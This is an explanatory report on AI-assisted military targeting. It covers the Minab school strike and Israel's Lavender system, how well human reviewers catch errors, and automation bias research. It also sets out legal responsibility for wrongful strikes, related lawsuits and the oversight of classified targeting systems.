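The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which intelligence analysts examine all the relevant evidence. Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although its forces were still attacking Iran and could have used the information. A US official disagreed that this was a lapse, saying the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took time because the failures went back years.

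Donald Trump initially said Iran was responsible. In the summer he said, "I don't think it was us," but he later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

By November, Palantir had begun to emphasize civilian protection in how it presents itself, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new functions in its software may protect civilians, as the company claims, but so far there is no public count of how many mistaken targets they have caught or missed.

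## Can the people who approve strikes catch the errors?

Militaries that use targeting software usually say that a person reviews every target before an attack. In principle, that person could catch a wrong label, an outdated file or a phone that has changed hands. How many of these errors the reviewer catches depends largely on the information available to them.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the evidence behind a nomination as well as its result, because a score of 92 out of 100 gives him nothing to check. If the file records that a man phoned a Hamas commander six times in May, the reviewer can look into the calls and perhaps find that the two are cousins.

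To catch an error, the person approving a strike needs time and a source that the software didn't use. Without a separate source, they will tend to repeat any mistakes in the files. Anyone who had checked SKYNET's match with the journalist Ahmad Zaidan against US government records would have found him listed as a terrorism suspect, and would probably have taken that as confirmation.

In a hypothetical target list of 100 people, ten are listed by mistake. One is a woman, four are men who now carry someone else's phone, and five are men whose intelligence files wrongly call them fighters. The reviewer adds one check at a time and performs each one perfectly.

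| Checks so far | Wrong names left | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Is the person male? | 9 of 99 | 9.1% |
| Reread the files the software used | 9 of 99 | 9.1% |
| Find out who has the phone today | 5 of 95 | 5.3% |
| Ask a source who knows the man independently | 0 of 90 | 0% |

Rereading the files would help if the software had misread them, but it can't help when the files themselves are wrong.

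Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse a strike, but the consequences of a mistake push him towards approval. His colleagues will remember if he rejects a strike on a real fighter who later kills someone. If he approves a strike that kills a civilian, the force will probably record the dead man as an enemy, and the reviewer may never learn he was wrong.

### Twenty seconds

One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. *Lavender Unveiled* (Agenjo, 2024) quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked that the target was a man, because officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. If so, he had permission to bomb, subject to an assessment of the harm to others.

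According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army early in the war gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. The journalist Yuval Abraham later told +972 Magazine's podcast that for many months checking a target's sex was the only check on identity. That check leaves nine of the ten wrong names on the invented list.

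Review was slower before the war. Several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises the Guardian's interviews. One source said that after 7 October, superiors shouted at staff to "bring us more targets". In a Middle East Eye report cited by The Conversation, another Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

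Whether the people who approved strikes could catch the errors depends on how long the military was willing to wait. 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts would need about 23 days to review 37,000 people at half an hour per name, but only about two hours at 20 seconds per name. Half an hour may be too short to find an independent source, but hundreds of investigators reportedly did this kind of work before the software existed.

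### The Israeli military's account

The IDF told the Guardian that its analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. It said its procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

In Elliott's summary, two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe a further stage in which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse the software's suggestions in a "target room". Mimran says they sometimes reject a target and send it back, but how often isn't public.

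Elliott notes that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second figure, and he doubts that its lawyers could keep up. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. But if they shared the targets equally, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, which is too little for a fresh investigation but far more than 20 seconds. The military had also probably examined some of the targets before the war.

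*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. Citing *The Washington Post*, it says the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, so it may not be typical. But if commanders had accepted low confidence, a longer review wouldn't necessarily have saved more people, because a reviewer could have real doubts about a man and still have to approve him as a target.

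### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can cause errors of commission, in which people act on the system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about the school in Minab may have made an error of omission.

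Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when evidence shows the system is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

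Better software may make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A targeting system can also appear constantly accurate because the force using it records wrongful kills as hits. Reviewers would then probably become less careful, although nobody has tested this in a targeting team.

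### Cadets and aircraft

There has been little research on how soldiers respond to such advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran a survey experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey.

They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn that surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. In that experiment, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew less or more. This pattern is similar to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their ability.

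Participants in both groups had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Each person completed ten rounds, some without advice.

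To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

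The adjusted estimates account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets' rate of automation bias was less than half the public's by either measure.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was common and about equal in both groups, but their figures for it are hard to interpret. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and someone who was already right had no reason to change. They say they analyzed advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which would give about 524 rounds with AI advice, and they report 516. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed, and many of the "rejections" may have come from cadets who were right from the start.

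The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a better-tested source is sensible, but it helps only if the description is true. An officer who had heard that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate could reasonably have trusted it, even if that figure mainly measured agreement with earlier suspicions.

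It is uncertain why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. When practising, they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

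### From the survey to the operations room

In the easy rounds, participants could find the right answer in the picture, which is probably why cadets could resist most of the wrong advice with even less time than the officer's 20 seconds. A reviewer, however well trained, can't tell from a man's name and score whether he is a fighter. The harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden, were more like the reviewer's situation, but the researchers left them out of the test because participants had no way to check the advice.

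The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in ten or once in a hundred cases has much less reason to stay alert. Nobody was pressing the cadets for more targets, and no one would die if they made a mistake. The survey also could not test errors of omission.

So the experiment doesn't estimate how many wrong nominations a real team would approve. But it suggests that automation bias isn't inevitable, at least for people who can check the advice and know how reliable its source is.

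### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that their users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level suits every situation. The policy therefore sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what evidence a reviewer must see.

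The directive also probably doesn't cover software that only suggests targets, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and a program that produces a list of names doesn't fire anything. The missile may count as a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that attacks targets a human has identified. But an analyst who accepts a name after 20 seconds has formally identified the target, so the design requirement is met. The Department of Defense says that people who authorise the use of these weapons must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

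A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked how Hegseth would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement. The new version was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has finished it.

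Congress may close the gap for suggestion software. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would also require the department to ensure that personnel actually exercise that judgement, which is stronger than requiring a design that allows them to. But NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve, and the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published its report.

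Someone would then have to turn the phrase into working procedures. The Pentagon office responsible for this kind of work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). An article in The Cove, an Australian army publication, offers five draft procedures for individual units because official doctrine hasn't yet provided them.

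### A safeguard or a formality?

The best evidence for human approval comes from people who have reviewed targets. The former US military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article says he took part in thousands of target reviews. He writes that on several occasions he raised a concern that prevented a strike which would "undoubtedly" have caused civilian casualties. A good reviewer can also seek information outside the data a program is limited to, for example by asking an aid group whether it employs the driver.

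But he describes reviews late in the American war in Afghanistan, when there were far fewer targets than in Gaza. He accepts that lawyers can't examine every file in a large war, and argues that this doesn't show a military is careless. He may be right, but it means his experience supports slow review and is weak evidence about review at the pace of Gaza or Iran.

The argument that approval becomes a formality at high volume rests largely on arithmetic. Fifty reviewers who need two hours per target can handle 200 targets in an eight-hour shift. If software nominates 1,000 a day, either 800 have to wait or each review shrinks to 24 minutes. Commanders can let targets wait, and for fixed sites and low-ranking suspects the delay may do little military harm. If they don't, faster software mostly reduces the time reviewers have to find its mistakes.

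A hurried approval can also make the data worse. The file shows that an officer confirmed the target, so a later analyst may think two independent judgements support the nomination when there was only one. If a developer used approved nominations as training labels, the model would learn from that approval as though someone had investigated the target.

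## Who can be held responsible for a wrongful strike?

A wrongful strike can involve an analyst who labelled the building years earlier, an engineer who built the software that listed it as a target, a commander who approved the list and a crew that fired. Each faces a different legal test, but nearly all the tests depend on what the person knew. A wrong label can therefore help cause a strike and also protect those who relied on it from liability, because they had a reason to think the target was lawful.

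Suppose an officer orders an attack on a school that a database lists as a barracks.

| What the officer knew | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| It was a school | The war crime of intentionally attacking a civilian building |
| There was a substantial risk that it was a school, and he didn't check | A war crime if the court accepts recklessness; doubtful at the International Criminal Court (ICC) |
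| Nothing, but a feasible check would have told him | A breach of the law of war by his state, and perhaps an offence under military law |
| Nothing, and no feasible check would have told him | Probably no violation |

Most disputes are about whether an officer was reckless, meaning he knowingly took an unjustified risk, or merely negligent. The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the officer lacked the required intent or knowledge. But in its 2003 Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

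### Operators and commanders

The person who fires usually has the best defence. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026), a law professor who helped draft the ICC's definitions of crimes, writes that someone who merely "pushed the button" would be criminally liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful. Rona adds that following orders is no defence when the orders are manifestly unlawful. But an order to strike a building listed as military doesn't look unlawful to the crew.

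A crew launching a cruise missile from a ship may know little more than the coordinates. A drone crew can watch the target, so if a child walks into view, it is harder for them to claim they didn't know.

American crews have rarely faced more than discipline for mistakes. After a US gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but said they had not committed a war crime because they hadn't known the building was a hospital. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

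A commander can be liable for an attack he ordered himself, or for crimes by people under him. Command responsibility applies if he knew, or had reason to know, that his forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute uses "should have known" instead of "had reason to know". Command responsibility also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the analysts and the crew honestly believed a wrong label, they did not commit one, and software does not count as a subordinate.

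That leaves the commander's own decisions. Rona thinks people who set the policies behind a strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. He points to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's slogan "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", which a prosecutor could use if there were proof that it had changed the rules and so led to an unlawful attack.

A commander may also know that a list contains errors without knowing where they are. If 1 per cent of its entries mislabel civilian buildings as military, he can honestly believe that any one target is lawful. But if he approves 1,000 targets without further checks, the chance of hitting at least one civilian building is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Lawyers normally judge each attack separately, so it is unclear whether near-certainty about the whole list would count as knowledge for any single strike. That near-certainty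 would at least be strong evidence that he should have ordered more checks.

### Data workers and suppliers

Under Additional Protocol I, the duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An annotator who draws boxes around trucks in training images does neither. To convict him as an accomplice, an ICC prosecutor would have to show that he acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which would be almost impossible if he made an honest mistake.

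The school building at Minab had once been part of the naval base, so its original label was correct, but nobody updated the main database when that changed. US military law may be better suited to this kind of failure. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) quotes Joseph Orenstein's argument in Just Security that Article 92 of the military code offers a more realistic route than the Rome Statute. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school. The prosecutor would still have to establish who was responsible for updating the database. Staff had reviewed the site several times, and each could argue that the update was someone else's job.

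The people who set up a targeting platform may be more exposed to liability than the annotators. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo notes that planners can choose which data sets a platform uses and have it flag old data. If they fed it outdated information, she argues, that was a preventable failure and in itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. That would violate the law of war but would not automatically be a crime.

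Suppliers are better protected. Palantir said after Minab that it was not responsible for the underlying data, and American case law would help it even if its software had been at fault. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to tell the military how often their models fail.

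US case law is a further obstacle for victims who sue. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the United States and the makers of the combat system on the warship that shot it down. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that there is no duty of reasonable care in wartime towards people the military directs force against. The crew had misidentified the civilian passengers, so the court's reasoning applies even to mistakes.

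### The state

Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for breaking the convention's rules where the case demands it. Discussing Iran, Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* likewise describes violations by US forces as internationally wrongful acts for which the United States is responsible.

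If the armed forces act on a wrong label, the strike is the state's act, whether a soldier, a contractor or a program wrote the label. The claimant has to show that the state broke a rule, but does not have to identify a guilty individual. Failing to take feasible precautions is enough. A government can hardly argue that a check was unfeasible when one of its own analysts had already recorded that the building was a school.

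Finding a court to hear the case is difficult. Foreign states generally have immunity in national courts, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States can veto action in the UN Security Council. Rona considers both criminal and state accountability for Minab unlikely.

### The UN finding on Minab

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. Its finding, published in September 2026, is the most detailed legal finding so far on a strike that relied on outdated target data.

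Its report, A/HRC/63/61, also covers a strike at Lamerd and Iran's repression of its own citizens. The investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). They counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, with direct hits on the centre of the school, and concluded from this that the school was "the intended point of impact".

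The UN mission then had to decide what the attackers knew. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters article published by Ynet, reports its finding that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and didn't sufficiently verify it. Earlier press reports blamed an old database entry, though both accounts could be true. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

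The mission found that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective was more than negligence. It said the United States had acted recklessly, attacking while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Without that awareness, the failure to verify would still break the law of war but would probably not be a war crime.

Bo had reached a similar view in March. She wrote that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself but can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue the attackers hadn't at least accepted the risk. Rona agreed that the United States had almost certainly failed to take proper precautions, but he was more cautious about whether the strike was a war crime. He noted that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when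 the attacker doesn't care what it hits, whereas the attackers at Minab had apparently aimed at a building they thought was part of a base.

The two views are compatible if the attackers knew the label might be wrong and chose not to find out. Someone can aim a missile precisely at a building without caring what the building is. The reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence would be important evidence of this. But a general warning that many files are out of date is weaker evidence than a warning about this particular building, and the public doesn't know exactly what the commanders saw.

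Other lawyers also had doubts about the mission's reasoning. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical, though its author does not doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. It quotes the mission's caveat that Washington had neither answered its requests for information nor fully disclosed its internal investigation. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding is about the United States as a country, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular officer knew.

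The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). After the report came out, the White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response, as quoted in these articles, addressed whether anyone had verified the target. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, had acknowledged that the Pentagon's own inquiry linked the strike to an American missile.

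The report isn't legally binding, and no international court can easily act on it. The ICC has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Some other countries could prosecute Americans who travel there.

A future US administration could also bring charges, as there is no time limit for prosecuting war crimes that caused death. Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act already covers negligent targeting of this kind, because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. That rule lists buildings devoted to religion, art, science and charity, but not schools, so he has to argue that a school belongs among them.

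### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, even with full access to the evidence. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines learn from experience, so that neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do.
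3. Nobody is therefore responsible for what those machines do.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. To fight a war justly, there must be someone who can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers can't, if they disclosed the weapon's limits and couldn't foresee its choices.
3. The commander can't, because he did not choose the target.
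4. The machine can't, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument applies less well to software that only suggests targets. An officer who investigates a name and approves a strike has chosen the target. If he spends 20 seconds on each name, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender, he has much less control over the choice, and the people who set that pace are also responsible.

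Matthias's second premise is also weaker than it looks, because developers can estimate how often a model will wrongly flag someone, even though they often can't predict whom. Anyone who believed Lavender was 90 per cent accurate had reason to expect thousands of wrong names on its list. They chose to accept those errors, and a person who knowingly accepts a risk can be responsible for the result without knowing who the victims will be.

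Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that a commander is responsible when artillery shells go astray, but thought that blaming the commander became less fair as the weapon made more of the choices. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the technology should be judged mainly by whether it distributes risk fairly, and that governments are therefore responsible for regulating how companies design and build it.

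The more serious problem is that commanders may have been told the wrong error rate. In the earlier invented example, a model picked 100 people, 30 of them civilians, but the force admitted only three errors. A commander who read those records would think he was accepting a 3 per cent risk when it was 30 per cent. He would have an honest excuse, and the blame would shift towards whoever decided not to identify the dead. False records can make it harder to prove recklessness as well as to train an accurate model.

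Others reply that the gap comes from a lack of evidence and political will. The Minab strike supports this view. People kept the database, developed the target, reportedly bypassed the warnings and approved the strike, and a prosecutor with access to the files could question each of them. After the Kabul strike, the military knew exactly who had taken part. Software can make the evidence harder to interpret, as Bo warns, but nobody has shown that a learning machine's behaviour prevented a prosecution in either case.

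This seems the better account of the systems in use today. It doesn't remove the gap completely, because a force could test a model honestly, check every target carefully and still kill a civilian. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that death.

### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a way to compensate such families. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be held responsible for them. (A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money.) In *War Torts* (2022), she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful.

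Her proposal would spare families from having to prove what an officer knew, which usually requires classified files. It would also give states a financial reason to check their data. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are wrong, each wrong strike kills five civilians, and the state pays $250,000 for each death. Every unchecked target then costs the state $12,500 on average. Checking would cost far less if an hour with recent satellite images caught nearly all the errors.

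The 1996 settlement of Iran's case at the ICJ over Flight 655 is a partial precedent. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed on the flight, about $250,000 per victim, without accepting legal liability. But the payment came eight years after the attack, and Iran had the means to bring an international case, which a family in a Yemeni village lacks.

States have reason to refuse a binding scheme, since they would owe money for lawful attacks. A rich country might also treat compensation as the price of killing civilians and stop looking for anyone to punish. Crootof's proposal would therefore work best alongside criminal law.

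Under her scheme, a family would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still have to show which country carried out the strike and that their relative was a civilian. If the attacking force had recorded him as an enemy killed in action and kept its reasons secret, it could cite that record to refuse payment. Settling such disputes would require outside investigators or a rule presuming that the dead were civilians.

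### Two journalists and the "Kill List"

People who think they have been wrongly targeted can try to sue before a strike kills them. In 2017 Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET had flagged as a likely courier, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government because they believed they were on a "Kill List". They asked the court to declare their inclusion unlawful and to bar the government from listing them until they could contest it, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Zaidan and Kareem et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al* (2018).

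Zaidan had a leaked government slide that labeled him a member of al-Qaeda. Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed his claim in June 2018 because she found it too speculative to infer from SKYNET's output that he was on a kill list. Her caution is understandable, since no public document shows that a SKYNET match led to a strike. But Zaidan had far better evidence than most people such a program flags, who would never learn that they had been flagged.

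Kareem had no such document, but he said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes over three months in 2016. One was a Hellfire missile attack on a vehicle connected to him, according to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018). Collyer found it plausible that the United States was targeting him and let him pursue his constitutional claims to due process and free speech. But she refused to review how the government nominated people for the list, Courthouse News reported, because she considered that a political question outside the courts' authority.

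The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure could harm national security. In 2019 Collyer dismissed the case on that ground. In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Kareem v. Haspel*, she wrote that there may be no right more essential than due process before the government takes a life, but that a court's power to protect even constitutional rights is limited.

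Kareem appealed and lost on different grounds. In the D.C. Circuit's *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), three judges held that he had not plausibly alleged that the United States carried out any of the five bombings or that they were aimed specifically at him. Several air forces were bombing Syria at the time. Without such an allegation he lacked standing (the right to bring the case), so the judges set aside the state secrets ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit.

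The appeals court therefore never decided whether secrecy alone could defeat an American's claim that his own government was trying to kill him. But its ruling creates a similar problem. Someone in Kareem's position has to allege facts about who attacked him and why before he can ask the government for evidence, and the government may be the only one that knows those facts.

### The Ramstein ruling

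Another approach is to sue a country that helps another carry out strikes. Ramstein, a US air base in Germany, relays signals between American operators and their drones. Two Yemenis who had lost relatives in a US drone strike in 2012 asked German courts to make the German government ensure that American use of the base complied with international law. American courts later dismissed a separate suit over the same strike because it raised a political question.

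The Yemenis won a partial victory in 2019, when a court in Münster ordered the government to do more to check that the strikes were lawful. Germany's highest administrative court reversed that decision in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025.

The Constitutional Court nevertheless accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect the lives of foreigners abroad. This duty arises only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk of systematic violations of the international law that protects life. The court found no such risk in this case. It gave weight to the German government's view on whether the American approach to choosing targets was legally defensible.

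This duty is narrower than the one the relatives wanted, because a single wrongful kill, even if proven, would not establish a systematic violation. Future claimants would need evidence that the United States repeatedly broke the law when choosing targets. Journalists and aid groups can gather some of it on the ground, but the United States holds the targeting criteria and most of the strike records.

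## What oversight could be applied to a classified targeting system?

Courts rarely see the evidence behind a strike, so oversight of a classified system mostly depends on people with security clearances who work for the military or the legislature. They can examine secret targets and methods and still tell the public how often the records are wrong. Several bodies already do some of this, but none is publicly known to check a targeting model's labels against outside evidence.

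### Lawyers, inspectors and committees

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state carries out the review itself and does not have to publish it. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Pentagon rules require a similar review of new weapons.

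These reviews suit missiles better than machine-learning models, because a missile's design changes little after it enters service, while a developer can retrain a model every week. The Red Cross's 2006 guide advises states to review modified weapons again, but it predates modern machine learning, and it is unclear how much retraining counts as a modification.

Software that only suggests targets may avoid review, because lawyers disagree about whether it is a means or method of warfare. There is a strong case for reviewing it, since it affects whom the force attacks. But a lawyer who accepts the developer's accuracy figure may still approve a bad system. In the earlier example of 200 recorded hits, the force's records gave the model a precision of 97 per cent when the real figure was 70 per cent. To discover that, the lawyer would have to ask who judged the test cases and what evidence they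 had.

Inspectors general audit a government department from within and report to Congress. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) published a critical evaluation of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, with some passages redacted. The inspectors collected documents from across the department, but officials in its policy office refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the programme's progress. US law also lets the defense secretary block an inspector general's audit on national security grounds, but he must explain the decision to Congress.

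That same month, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle at Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes. An inquiry like this could check whether the military described the dead correctly, if the inspectors get the underlying intelligence. They may also need more staff. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*, the average Cabinet department's inspector general has over 19 per cent fewer employees than in December 2024, though the Pentagon's figure may differ.

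Congressional committees control the military's budget and can question commanders. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, describes testimony by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Cooper told a Senate committee that his command had not looked into the reports. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend doing so, and that only the school in Minab matched an American strike.

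The question was answered within days, but nobody could have investigated 40 sites in Iran over a weekend. The team presumably compared the reports with its own strike records. In Iraq, reporters found that such records were incomplete and that the locations in them were sometimes wrong by hundreds of metres.

Since 2018 the law has also required the Pentagon to report every year on civilians killed in its operations. This requirement doesn't cover CIA strikes, and in 2019 Donald Trump revoked an order that had required a public annual count covering other agencies' strikes. The Pentagon's report can include only deaths that the military has recognised as civilian, so it would leave out a farmer whom the military had recorded as an enemy.

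### How the Pentagon built a programme and then cut it

The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 was the Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to learn from mistakes that harm civilians. It drew on nine earlier studies and listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by the end of September 2025. One objective was to reduce misidentification and cognitive bias, and another was to standardise reporting and build a database of civilian harm.

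The plan put specialists in the military's regional commands. Some studied where civilians lived and worked, some formed "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind a target, and others assessed reports of casualties. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained them and collected lessons. The specialists could advise commanders but could not veto strikes, as Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments, explained in the Daily Herald's *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm*.

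The inspector general's main finding was that the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025, though an appendix to the report lists six. Hiring had been slow, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The database was due to enter service in October 2025, but users who tested it had found it unusable.

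The inspectors also found that the Joint Staff had promoted standard terms for confidence in intelligence but had not specified how confident an officer must be to identify a target. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for standard terms. The missing threshold matters for training a model because "positively identified" may mean different things in records from different commands.

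The Trump administration began dismantling the programme in February 2025. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, gives somewhat higher original staff numbers than other accounts do:

| Part of the programme | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
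| All staff | More than 160 | About 10 per cent of the original number | Just Security |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |
| The centre | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |

The Army also stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. In a draft memo, Army officials argued that the centre duplicated work done elsewhere and that closing it would save money for "lethality and combat readiness". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

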